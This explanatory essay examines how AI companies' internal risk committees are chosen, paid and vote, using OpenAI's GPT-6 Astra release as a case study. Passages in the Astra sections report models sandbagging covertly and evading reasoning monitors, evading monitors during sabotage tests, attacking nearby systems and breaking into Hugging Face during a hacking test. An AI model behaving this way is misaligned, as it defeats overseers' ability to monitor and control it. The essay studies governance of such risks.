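# How recruitment, pay and open voting affect internal AI risk review

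## How AI companies review risk before a decision

Internal risk review is a company's own process for judging whether an AI model's risks are acceptable before the company decides whether to train the model further, let staff use it, or release it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft have published rules for such a process. The rules cover severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, and not everyday faults like wrong answers.

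Usually, an AI company chooses and pays the people who review its risks, and they give their opinions in front of colleagues. These conditions may lead reviewers to approve too readily, but this is hard to test because companies publish the verdicts and very little about how the reviewers reached them.

### One model's path to release

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, is a good example because its rules are fairly detailed and it made a hard decision under them in September 2026, about a model named GPT-6 Astra.

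OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the company's rules for three areas of risk: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each area has two thresholds. A model at the "High" level significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before deploying it. A model at the "Critical" level opens a new route to severe harm with no ready precedent, and OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

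OpenAI staff run automated tests on every model that the rules cover and compile the results into a Capabilities Report. They send it to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal group that reviews model risk and advises the company's leadership. The SAG can find that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", which might involve expert attacks on the model or a laboratory study. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report, which describes the ways severe harm could occur, the protections against each, how well those protections work, and how much risk remains. The SAG then recommends deployment, asks for more evaluation, or finds the safeguards insufficient and proposes changes. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and may reject the SAG's advice.

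Astra went through this process in about four weeks. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in the model. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for the latest models that OpenAI meant to deploy. The reasons were Astra and an incident in which different OpenAI models, during a test of their hacking skills, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) stated that by September 1 the company had classified Astra as Critical, the first time it had given any model that label, and had judged the safeguards good enough for release.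 OpenAI released Astra on September 3.

Each of those steps required considerable judgment. To reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, a model must be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from only a high-level goal. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives strong but not uniform evidence that Astra can do this. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of 41 known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine, but OpenAI thought the score might be inflated because the model could have seen those flaws in training. OpenAI's staff therefore built a second test from newer flaws, and its experts also had Astra attack a hardened browser and the core of an operating system. Astra broke the browser after 29 hours. The experts then discovered that their copy lacked some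 of the commercial version's protections, and Astra needed 12 more hours to break the official release. It broke the operating system in less than 12 hours. In tests by Irregular, an outside security laboratory, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for OpenAI's previous model, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

Reasonable reviewers could have disagreed about whether this counted as "many hardened systems", and OpenAI chose the more cautious label. Pass marks can also be a matter of opinion. OpenAI set provisional marks for three new tests of Critical biological capability after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and admits that setting them was difficult.

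The evidence on safeguards left even more room for judgment. Several results favored release. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks (prompts that try to trick a model into giving forbidden help), compared with 59% for its predecessor. Four private firms searched for jailbreaks at OpenAI's request and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. In a test that gave models a chance to attack nearby systems instead of doing their assigned task, Astra never attempted an attack, while its predecessor did so in 56% of runs.

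OpenAI found Astra harder to monitor than its predecessor. When researchers told Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught it less than 11% of the time. The same monitor had nearly always caught the predecessor. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, the company would probably be unable to catch it reliably. The UK's AI Security Institute also found that Astra had capabilities that could help it evade monitoring, though the institute had limited time and could not finish the tests it wanted to run on Astra as an agent.

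The SAG has to decide, without a formula, whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Two honest people could weigh the monitoring results quite differently, so if members leaned one way for reasons unrelated to the evidence, that could affect the decision.

In its public summary of the safeguards, OpenAI writes that an internal Safeguards Report informed the SAG's recommendation and the leadership's determination that the safeguards were sufficient. This sentence suggests that the SAG recommended release, but it does not state this outright or give a count of members for and against. OpenAI does not mention the SAG in its announcements of August 7, August 18 and September 1.

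OpenAI also had to make an earlier judgment call. For Critical cyber capability, the framework requires it to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI says it paused some training, continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and restarted its large training run on August 28. This partial halt may well have satisfied the rule, but someone had to decide that it did, and OpenAI has not identified who.

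### Who sits on OpenAI's committees

OpenAI describes the SAG as an internal group of company leaders from different functions. Leadership appoints the members and the chair for one-year terms and may reappoint them to keep experience in the group. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, and OpenAI expects the role to rotate. A member who wants to stay on therefore depends each year on the people whose launches the group reviews. The reviewers belong to OpenAI, which is also the reviewed party, meaning the company, team or sponsor whose project is being judged.

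The framework does not list the SAG's members, give the group's size or mention pay. The members are company leaders, so they presumably receive their normal OpenAI salary and equity, but whether they get anything extra for serving on the SAG is not public. The framework also does not describe a vote. The chair's power to make final decisions could mean that members vote and the chair breaks ties, or that members discuss the matter and the chair then decides.

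The SAG is supposed to recommend further actions that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk, so reviewers have to keep the launch in mind as they write. It also cannot delay a decision by withholding its advice, because leadership can act without it. But the group can demand deeper testing and ask independent experts for an opinion on the evidence. Outside assessors from four organizations have also begun work inside the company, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI promises to document the SAG's decisions and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation. The framework does not require the record to show who held which view, and it makes no provision for a minority report, a written statement of reasons by members who disagree with the verdict.

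The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) sits above the leadership and oversees safety decisions at OpenAI. It belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit at the top of the company's structure. The board, not management, forms the committee. Under the framework, the SSC can examine the process, review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. The SSC's membership is more public than the SAG's. In September 2024 OpenAI announced Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair, with three other directors. Pay is also easier to trace than at the SAG, because American nonprofits have to list what they pay their directors in an annual tax return. Boards and their committees ordinarily decide by majority vote, but OpenAI doesn't publish the SSC's vote tallies.

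### What has changed since April 2025

The appointment rules appear to be the same. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet new laws in California and the European Union, refers readers to the 2025 document for details on who decides on deployment. At the launch, OpenAI wrote that the older framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. The Astra decision in September followed the same order, with the SAG making a recommendation and leadership then deciding.

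In August OpenAI promised to revise the Preparedness Framework so that it covers training as well as deployment. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, goes further and calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning continues. OpenAI aspires to make this documentation a safety case, the kind of structured, evidence-based argument that the aviation and nuclear industries use to show that a system's risks are acceptable. However, it doubts that a case for an AI model can yet be as rigorous as one for a reactor. By November 18, the date of OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company required one review before a model moved from research to staff use and another before it moved from staff use to release.

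These reviews come earlier and more often. Under the 2025 rules, review focused mostly on the launch decision, when a company has already spent its money and may have told its customers. Objecting during training may be easier because the work is less finished, but each added review is another occasion when someone has to tell colleagues to stop. A safety case changes what reviewers read, but doesn't by itself change who they are or who appointed them. Typically, the team that wants to go ahead writes the case, and the reviewers look for flaws in it.

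A committee that meets for a few hours depends heavily on whoever wrote the report in front of it, so the organisation of the staff who prepare the evidence also matters. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and given the work to senior people in existing teams. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports that the company denied having disbanded the team and said that its research leaders for cyber, biological and self-improvement risks all report to its head of safety. The two accounts are closer than they sound, since in both of them separate leaders are responsible for the work.

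### Other companies

Under the Responsible Scaling Policy of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, two individuals decide whether a model may go ahead. They are the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. The company keeps its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust informed. The Trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect some of the board's directors. Anthropic named its co-founder Jared Kaplan as Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024, and the trustees' names are also public. When Anthropic introduced the Trust in 2023, it said that trustees serve for one year and vote among themselves to choose new trustees, but this vote does not cover decisions about models.

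Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework leaves the decision to an appropriate governance body. The February 2025 version gave examples including an AGI Safety Council and a Responsibility and Safety Council. The company has sometimes named the councils' leaders but has not published full membership lists. Microsoft's rules, also from February 2025, are closer to a normal management sign-off. Staff send their assessment and a recommendation to the executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, for a decision.

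| Reviewers | Who picks them | Names | Pay for reviewing | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's SAG | Company leadership | None in the framework | Not public | None described; the chair makes final decisions |
| OpenAI's SSC | The board | Public | Traceable as directors' pay | No tallies public; boards ordinarily vote |
| Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The company | Public | Not public | None described |
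| Google DeepMind's councils | Not public | Some leaders only | Not public | None described |
| Microsoft's executive officers or delegates | The company | Offices, not individuals | Not public | None described |

Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet, are publicly traded, so they must disclose what they pay a few top executives. Because that pay is for running a company, it doesn't show what a reviewer stands to gain or lose by objecting to a launch.

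In the published descriptions of these companies' management-level reviews, no panel votes on a model by show of hands. The worry about open voting still applies to discussion, because a member who tells a meeting "I would not ship this" is as exposed as one who raises a hand against it, and everyone who speaks afterward has heard the objection. Discussion may even be harder for a doubter, since a chair can take silence for agreement, whereas a vote at least forces each person to take a position.

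### Errors, influence and forms of voting

Approval bias is a tendency to approve more often than the evidence and the consequences of error justify. A committee can make two kinds of error. It makes a false approval when it clears a model that is too risky, such as one that a novice then uses to make a pathogen. It makes a false rejection when it blocks a model that is safe enough, for example by holding back for a year a model that would have helped hospitals fix their software and harmed nobody.

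The costs matter to the definition as much as the evidence does. Suppose that, on the evidence, the probability that a model is too risky is *p*. Let *A* be the cost of a false approval and *R* the cost of a false rejection. Approving then has an expected cost of *p* × *A*, and rejecting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *R*. Approval is the better choice only when

*p* < *R* / (*A* + *R*).

If a false approval would be nine times as bad as a false rejection, the cutoff is a 10% chance that the model is too risky. A committee that accepts that ratio and still approves models with a 20% chance of being too risky has an approval bias. Those approvals will turn out fine four times in five, which is partly why the bias is hard to notice from inside the committee. If a false approval could cause a catastrophe, the cutoff can be far below 10%. People who agree about the test results can disagree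 about whether to approve a model because they differ on how bad a false approval (*A*) and a false rejection (*R*) would be.

Psychologists distinguish two reasons people go along with a group. Normative influence means going along to avoid disapproval or other social penalties, as when a committee member thinks the safeguards are too weak but keeps quiet because she doesn't want to be the one who spoils the launch. Informational influence means going along because other people's views seem to be evidence, as when a biologist on the committee accepts a verdict on hacking from a colleague who has spent a month testing for it. The biologist's reasoning is sound unless the colleague was also relying on someone else, in which case agreement among five members may provide no more evidence than one member's opinion.

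The way a group collects its members' views can strengthen or weaken their tendency to copy one another and their fear of trouble for dissenting. In an open vote, such as a show of hands, others can see how each member voted. In a secret ballot, such as unmarked slips dropped into a box, no one can link a vote to a member. Members may also vote sequentially, hearing earlier votes before giving their own, or simultaneously, without hearing one another. If everyone writes down an answer before anyone reads theirs out, the vote is simultaneous but still open. This stops members from copying the first speaker, but a member who expects trouble for voting "no" still has reason to fear it. A secret ballot addresses that fear, but it doesn't change opinions that members formed earlier by listening to a confident colleague.

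No published study has measured votes inside an AI company's risk committee, or compared what members thought in private with what they said in the meeting. That comparison would reveal pressure to conform. The nearest evidence comes from conformity experiments and from studies of company boards, research-ethics boards and the expert panels that advise drug regulators, whose votes researchers have been able to count.

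## The case for and against invited, well-paid and named reviewers

There are no votes from AI companies to study, so people who disagree about the companies' committees argue from how committees work in general. Critics think a company that picks its reviewers, pays them well and sees how each one votes will hear too few objections. Defenders think a company needs these arrangements to get competent people to do a hard job properly. Few people hold either view in full. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) is the fullest treatment for AI companies and has arguments for both sides. Most of the other arguments come from economists' models of committees and psychologists' experiments, none of which were about AI.

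### Invitation

Critics worry that choosing reviewers by invitation leaves out the people most likely to object before anyone has looked at the evidence, even if nobody asks candidates how they would vote. A leader who has to name a few colleagues will tend to think of people who are sensible and easy to work with, and the engineer who held up the last launch may not seem to be either. People who think the company shouldn't build such models at all have mostly not applied for jobs there, so few of them can be invited.

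Short terms let the company choose members again once it knows how each one behaved. Schuett and colleagues make a milder version of this point. They think a company could influence a board's direction over time by continuing to appoint new members, and that a board is more independent if it chooses its own new members after the first ones. They would allow removal only by a special majority and for a special reason, and never because of the substance of a member's decisions. One-year terms, like those on OpenAI's SAG, weaken that last protection.

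Defenders of invited reviewers argue first that expertise is scarce. To judge whether GPT-6 Astra's attack on a hardened browser mattered, a reviewer had to know a lot about browsers. A lottery would produce more independent members, but some couldn't tell a strong Safeguards Report from a weak one and would end up trusting whoever wrote it. Employees also know whom to ask. Schuett and colleagues expect internal boards to get information more easily than external ones, which have to rely on public information and whatever the company shares. But they also think employees would find it much harder to play an adversarial role and would have less protection if they did.

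Invited members do sometimes object. Directors at Axon, which makes tasers, appointed the first members of its outside ethics board. In 2022 the company announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting the ethics board, and nine of the ethics board's eleven members publicly resigned. This is a counterexample to the idea that reviewers chosen by a company stay quiet, but a limited one. The members had careers elsewhere and were reacting to being bypassed, so their resignations are weak evidence of how they would have voted in an ordinary meeting.

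Critics and defenders of invitation disagree partly because they compare it with different alternatives. Critics compare invited reviewers with equally expert reviewers chosen by someone else, while defenders compare them with reviewers who know less. A formation committee, which Schuett and colleagues often favor for the first appointments, could look for expertise without leaving the choice to the people whose launch is under review. That would keep most of what the defenders want, although someone still has to pick the formation committee.

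### Pay

Axon's members had little money at stake. The company paid each of them $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each of two official meetings a year, so resigning cost a member about $15,000 a year. Members of Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on content on Facebook and Instagram, reportedly earn six figures for part-time work. Critics would expect Meta's members to hesitate more before making trouble, even if nobody threatened them.

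Who controls reviewers' pay may matter more than the amount. Schuett and colleagues warn that a company could use funding as leverage over a board, and they prefer indirect arrangements. Meta, for example, pays into a trust several years in advance, so it can't easily cut the money after one unwelcome decision. An internal committee lacks this protection, because its members' salaries, promotions and equity all come from the company they review. A successful launch can also make their equity worth more.

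Defenders of paying reviewers reply that careful review takes time, and that people with the right skills have other uses for theirs. Schuett and colleagues consider unpaid service reasonable only for part-time or light-touch boards, and think it would be extremely difficult to recruit qualified people to a full-time board without pay. Unpaid seats also tend to go to people who can afford to work for free, or whose employers have their own reasons to pay for their time.

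Higher pay doesn't necessarily attract better people. *Committee Design with Endogenous Participation* (Hahn, 2013) models experts who know their own ability and decide whether to apply for a committee. Able experts gain from serving because the committee's work reveals their ability, which raises their pay afterward. Suppose employers pay 200 to an expert they know is able, 100 to one they know is less able, and 150 to one they can't judge. An able expert whom employers can't yet judge could accept 100 for a term on the committee, because she would recover the 50 she loses by earning 200 instead of 150 in the next term. Less able experts gain less from having their ability revealed, so they need a higher fee to apply. As the fee rises above the minimum that able experts will accept, the share of less able members rises.

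This works only if outsiders learn something about how well the committee did. Outsiders don't know who sits on the SAG, so its members can't build much of a public reputation there, and pay has to do more to attract competent people. The experts in Hahn's model also have no stake in the verdict. The model is about whether pay attracts competent people, and it leaves open whether pay makes them agreeable. The critics fear that it does, and studies of company directors can test this more directly.

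### Named votes

*Group Decision Making with Balanced Procedures*, by Boyer-Kassem and Imbert, makes a case against open votes. When committee members vote aloud and in turn, normative influence can lead them to endorse a view they don't privately hold. Psychologists have reproduced this effect in conformity experiments.

*Social Pressure, Transparency, and Voting in Committees* (Name-Correa and Yildirim, 2019) models the idea mathematically. In the model, an observer wants the project approved and blames members who vote no. The whole committee shares the blame for a rejection if the observer sees only the verdict, but only the objectors are blamed if each vote is visible. Every member therefore lowers her standard for approval when votes are open.

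They conclude that open votes are sometimes better, because lower standards can be an improvement. Each expert judges one aspect of a project, and in the basic version every expert must approve. Suppose two experts each see a quality score for their own aspect, with all values between −1 and 1 equally likely. Without pressure, each approves a score above zero, and both approve a quarter of projects. To get the best average quality overall, each should approve anything above −1/3, and 44% of projects would pass. A little pressure moves the experts toward that standard, but too much pushes them past it. If approval needs only a weak majority, a secret ballot is always better, because the danger is that bad projects pass.

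I doubt that the first half of this carries over to catastrophic risk.

A model that helps a novice make a pathogen is too risky even if it has excellent protection against hacking, and a biologist is right to object on that ground alone. Averaging makes sense for an academic promotion, where good research can make up for dull teaching, but not for a risk review.

Visible votes also make it easier to bribe a committee, since the briber can check how each member voted. *A Capture Theory of Committees*, by Name-Correa and Yildirim, cites a finding by Dal Bó that an outsider can capture a committee at almost no cost when votes are public. It adds that larger committees cost more to capture, and that keeping members anonymous can help prevent capture. An AI company wouldn't need bribes to influence its reviewers, because it already decides on their promotions and reappointments.

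Defenders answer that people work harder when their names are on the result. A member who votes in secret can skim the report and follow the majority, which is harder to do if she has to explain her vote. *Information acquisition and transparency in committees (2012)* models a committee in which learning more before voting takes effort. Members put in more of that effort when their votes are visible, and the committee is more often right. In Hahn's model, published votes also attract abler experts for a given fee and committee size, because weak ones would rather not have a record. But the best committee with published votes and the best one without them do equally well in that model, once each sets its fee correctly.

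### The critics' argument as a calculation

Small pressures on individuals can have a large effect on a committee. Suppose nine members review a model that is in fact too risky, and five objections block it. If each member objects independently with probability *q*, the chance of a block is the sum, for *k* from 5 to 9, of

C(9, *k*) × *q*^*k* × (1 − *q*)^(9 − *k*),

where C(9, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* objectors from nine people. The inputs below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them in an AI company.

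| Committee | Chance that each member objects | Chance of a block |
|---|---|---|
| None of the pressures | 0.60 | 73% |
| The company selects the members | 0.50 | 50% |
| It also pays them well | 0.45 | 38% |
| They also vote openly, which silences a third of the remaining objectors | 0.30 | 10% |

Each member's chance of objecting falls by half, from 0.60 to 0.30, but the committee's chance of blocking the model falls by a factor of seven. The expected number of objections drops from 5.4, just over the five needed to block, to 2.7, so five would be unlikely. Open voting looks like the worst of these pressures only because the example gives it the largest effect.

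The same pressures also reduce mistaken objections. If the model is safe and each member wrongly objects with probability 0.2, the committee blocks it about 2% of the time. If each member's probability falls to 0.1, the committee blocks it about 0.1% of the time. The benefit is small because the committee already rarely blocked safe models.

Defenders can use the same formula. Suppose expertise, paid time and the need to explain a vote raise a member's chance of objecting to an unsafe model from 0.6 to 0.7, and lower the chance of a mistaken objection from 0.2 to 0.1. The committee then blocks 90% of unsafe models and almost no safe ones. But competence can't make up for pressures as strong as those in the table. If those pressures halve the rate of objection, even members who recognize every unsafe model each object only half the time, and the committee blocks 50% of unsafe models, down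 from the original 73%. The dispute therefore depends heavily on how large the pressures are.

### When members make the same mistakes

Independence is the least realistic assumption in the calculation. All nine members read the same Safeguards Report, and if it leaves out a flaw, most of them will probably miss it. A leader who invites people with similar training makes shared mistakes even more likely.

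To include this simply, suppose that the nine members vote as one person in half of all reviews, with the same probabilities as above, and decide independently in the other half. The next table applies both versions to 1,000 models, of which 100 are unsafe. "Before" means objection rates of 0.6 for unsafe models and 0.2 for safe ones, and "after" means 0.3 and 0.1.

| Committee | False approvals | False rejections |
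|---|---|---|
| Independent, before | 27 | 18 |
| Independent, after | 90 | 1 |
| Half the reviews as one, before | 33 | 99 |
| Half the reviews as one, after | 80 | 45 |

With independent members, the pressures add 63 false approvals and prevent 17 false rejections, which makes the committee's decisions worse overall unless a false rejection is nearly four times as bad as a false approval. With shared mistakes, the pressures add 47 false approvals and prevent about 53 false rejections. The committee under pressure then does slightly better if the two errors are equally bad, but far worse if a false approval is nine times as bad. The critics' conclusion therefore depends on an assumption about the relative harm of the two errors as well as one about pressure, although most people would accept the assumption about harm for catastrophic risks.

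Open voting can also silence all the objectors at once, whereas the first table assumes that it silences each remaining objector separately. Suppose that nobody dares to object in a third of meetings, perhaps those where the chief executive has made her wishes clear, and that everyone speaks freely in the rest. Each member still objects 30% of the time on average, but the committee blocks 25% of unsafe models instead of 10%. The average rate of objection therefore isn't enough to tell how well a committee works.

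### Known and unknown audiences

Experiments support the defenders' claim that named votes make people think, but only under certain conditions. Psychologists use "accountability" for the expectation of having to justify one's views to someone. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews a large body of research on when accountability reduces bias, when it has no effect and when it makes bias worse. A central distinction in this work is whether people know their audience's views.

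In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 people about four disputed policies, including capital punishment and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some answered anonymously. Others expected to justify their answers to another participant, and either believed this person was liberal, believed the person was conservative, or knew nothing about the person's views. Some participants wrote down their thoughts before stating a position, and others did so afterward.

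Among those who wrote their thoughts first, people facing an audience whose views they didn't know showed the most complex thinking. They scored 2.05 on a seven-point scale of how well someone considers and connects several sides of an issue, compared with 1.56 for the anonymous group. People who knew their audience's views scored 1.66 or 1.76, and they moved toward those views. On a seven-point scale of liberalism, answers averaged 4.8 when anonymous, about 5.5 for a liberal audience and about 4.4 for a conservative one.

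The pattern changed among people who had already stated a position. When they expected to have to justify it, they thought in simpler ways than the anonymous group and mostly looked for reasons they were right.

Tetlock said in an interview with Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability don't improve judgment. In his view, accountability helps only when people expect, before they decide, to answer to an audience they respect and whose views they don't know, and when they are under no pressure to defend what they said or did earlier.

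An AI company's reviewers rarely have such an audience. They usually know that leadership hopes to launch, and often roughly when. Earlier commitments may also matter. If the same people review an OpenAI model before staff use and again before release, in the second review they have to reconsider a model they have already passed. A separate group for the second review would avoid this, but would have to learn the case from scratch.

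A secret ballot might not fully solve the problem either. In the experiment, people shifted toward a known audience's view only when they had time to think first, and the shift shrank once the researchers accounted for the thoughts participants had written down. The participants seem to have partly persuaded themselves of the audience's view. A reviewer who has spent a week imagining how to explain her verdict to the chief executive could also move toward the chief executive's view and vote accordingly, even in secret.

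The experiment measured how complex people's thinking was, not whether they were right, and nobody's job depended on the answers. *Do the Right Thing* used a setting closer to office life, a simulated meeting about an advertisement with staff from several advertising agencies. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasize information that was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information.

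### When objecting makes a reviewer look able

Economists have reached a more favorable view of named votes by assuming that members want to look competent. *Decision making in committees* (Levy, 2007) models a committee whose members each try to improve their own reputation for ability. If outsiders see only the verdict, they have to judge every member by it, and Levy finds that members then go along with whatever leaning already exists. For example, if a reform needs a supermajority to pass, members vote against reforms more often, which makes reforms even harder to pass than the rule alone would. When outsiders can see individual votes, this effect disappears and the committee accepts more reforms.

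A visible vote against expectations can help a reviewer's reputation, because less able reviewers tend to go with the default. Suppose 30% of models are too risky and half the reviewers are able. Able reviewers always judge correctly, so they object 30% of the time. Less able reviewers mostly follow the expectation that a model is fine, and object 10% of the time. An outsider who sees an objection should then think it 75% likely that the reviewer is able, compared with 44% for an approval.

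For AI review, the effect of named votes depends on the default. If a launch will go ahead unless a majority stops it, blocking is the "reform", and Levy's result suggests that named votes would lead to more blocks, the opposite of what the critics expect. But if a release needs a supermajority, releasing is the reform, and named votes would lead to more releases.

More objections aren't always better. *Public versus Secret Voting in Committees* (Mattozzi and Nakaguma, 2022) describes a model by Levy in which able members whose votes are visible go against the expected option too often, to set themselves apart from less able members. Levy also finds that secret voting can lead to better decisions than open voting under the right voting rule. The nine-member example shows how much the rule matters. If three objections were enough to block a model, and each member objected to unsafe models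 30% of the time and to safe ones 10% of the time, the committee would block 54% of the unsafe models and 5% of the safe ones.

Concern for reputation can also spoil the discussion before the vote. Fehrler and Hughes (2015), in *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, studied pairs who could leave the status quo only if both members agreed. In private, members could admit when their evidence was weak and defer to a partner who knew more. When an evaluator could see both the discussion and the votes, nobody wanted to admit this, and members stuck to their first position because changing it would make them look ignorant.

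Suppose half the members are able, the rest read the evidence correctly 60% of the time, and the status quo is to hold the model back. By Fehrler and Hughes's formula for secrecy, the pair makes the wrong decision on 10% of safe models and 10% of unsafe ones. If each member instead votes only on her own evidence, the pair releases 4% of unsafe models but holds back 36% of safe ones. If the status quo is to launch, the pair releases 36% of unsafe models and holds back 4% of safe ones. Fehrler and Hughes's laboratory results broadly matched the theory, although people shared more information in the open than it predicted.

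Mattozzi and Nakaguma add members who have a personal interest in one option. When votes are visible, a competent member who knows the right answer but would gain from the wrong one has a reason to vote correctly, since a wrong vote would damage her reputation. But members who don't know the answer are also pushed to vote, because abstaining looks weak. In their model, visible votes lead to better decisions when personal interests are strong, and secret votes do when they are weak. Their laboratory results were consistent with this. Informed people voted correctly more often in public when interests were strong, and uninformed people abstained more often in secret when interests were weak. This is awkward for the critics, who think AI companies' reviewers have strong financial interests but also want the reviewers' votes hidden.

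### Where the two views part

Both sides can accept these results and still disagree, because they assume different people are watching the vote. If the chief executive wants a launch and can see who objects, Tetlock's experiments and Name-Correa and Yildirim's model both suggest that reviewers will drift toward approval. If she mainly wants to learn which reviewers have good judgment, Levy's model implies that open voting will make them more willing to oppose the default. When two observers want opposite things, Name-Correa and Yildirim find that members respond to the net blame, so a reviewer who feared outside regulators more than her managers might object too often.

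Reputational incentives also depend on people finding out who was right. Hahn, Fehrler and Hughes, and Mattozzi and Nakaguma all assume that everyone eventually learns which option was correct. In AI review, people often won't learn this. If the committee blocks a dangerous model, the harm never occurs, so the objectors can't show that they prevented anything. Members who vote to approve a dangerous model will often look right anyway if it is released. An objector is most likely to be publicly proved right if the company releases the model over her objection and something goes wrong.

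## The view that the power to overrule matters more than the vote

In the nine-member examples above, five objections block a model. At OpenAI the SAG only advises, so the chief executive could go ahead with a launch even if every member recommended against it. Who can overrule the members may therefore matter much more than whether they vote by show of hands or secret ballot.

### What an advisory vote can achieve

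The SAG can't stall a launch either. OpenAI writes in the Preparedness Framework that the group cannot "filibuster". The rule sensibly prevents a committee that is losing an argument from asking for more and more tests until the company gives up on a safe model. But it also means leaders don't have to reject advice they dislike, since they can decide before the advice arrives.

The SAG has more authority at earlier stages. It makes the final decision in unclear cases about whether the framework covers a model, and it approves the threat models, which describe how each kind of severe harm could occur. These powers affect which models get a review and what reviewers look for. They don't let the SAG stop a launch, and leadership also has the final say on changes to the framework.

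A rough calculation shows when the power to overrule matters most. Suppose a model is in fact too risky. For an objection to stop it, the staff's report has to reveal the problem, the committee has to object, and leadership has to accept the objection. If *i*, *v* and *h* are the chances of each step, given the steps before it, the chance of a stop is

*i* × *v* × *h*.

Here *h* covers only launches that leadership would otherwise have approved, because an objection changes nothing if the chief executive would have cancelled the launch anyway. The table uses invented figures and assumes the report reveals the problem 80% of the time.

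| Chance that the committee objects | Leadership accepts 30% of objections | Leadership accepts 80% of objections | Leadership must accept every objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12% | 32% | 40% |
| 90% | 22% | 58% | 72% |

If leadership accepts 30% of objections, taking away its power to overrule a timid committee raises the chance of a stop from 12% to 40%, while making the committee bolder raises it only to 22%. But if leadership already accepts 80% of objections, making the committee bolder helps more, raising the chance from 32% to 58%, compared with 40% for ending the override. People who think voting rules are secondary are in effect assuming that leaders often overrule objections. AI companies have not published the figures that would show whether they do.

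The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, wants OpenAI to remove its leadership's ability to override the company's Safety Advisory Group. This was the first recommendation to OpenAI in the July 2026 edition of the institute's *AI Safety Index*, for which seven outside experts graded nine AI companies. OpenAI received a C, the second-highest grade. The institute also complained that it was unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives.

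Ending the override would put more pressure on the SAG. Leadership would still appoint its members, and a chief executive who couldn't reject their advice would have more reason to choose agreeable ones. Members might also object less often, because they could no longer leave leadership to weigh the lost revenue, and those who objected would take all the blame for a canceled launch. Even so, in the 30% column of the table, the reform would still help unless the timid committee's rate of objection fell from 50% to 15% or lower.

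### The board and the release of Astra

OpenAI's board can reverse leadership's decisions, including the chief executive's. Fortune (2025) described the SSC as a four-person panel with the authority to halt the release of systems it finds unsafe. The framework gives the panel less authority than that, since it assigns the power to reverse decisions to the board as a whole. In the Associated Press interview that Fortune published, the SSC's chair, Zico Kolter, declined to say whether the panel had ever halted or delayed a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

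GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's first Critical model, was an obvious case for the SSC to examine. Yet neither OpenAI's September 1 announcement nor its *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, mentions the SSC. There appears to be no public account of whether the SSC met about Astra, whether it voted, or what its members thought of the evidence.

OpenAI published its own reasons. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as its predecessor. OpenAI would monitor all outside use in which Astra operated tools, and would at first limit advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. It also disclosed that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when researchers asked it to commit sabotage. It said such results came largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring,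 and that Astra was otherwise less likely than its predecessor to violate safety restrictions.

Outsiders can weigh that argument, but they can't tell whether Kolter and the other directors heard it before the launch or found it convincing. The "we" in "We believe Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk" could refer to the chief executive, the SAG, the SSC or all of them.

No government had a veto either. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the American review before release was voluntary and not a form of clearance, and that Europe had no check before release. Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the American reviewers asked for no changes.

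Still, OpenAI was willing to delay launches over safety concerns. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reports that on August 7 the company expanded its testing and paused internal activities that fell short of stricter security rules. Its new monitoring required about 20% more computing power, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Later in September, OpenAI held back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, saying it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorization, according to *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns* (Parks, 2026).

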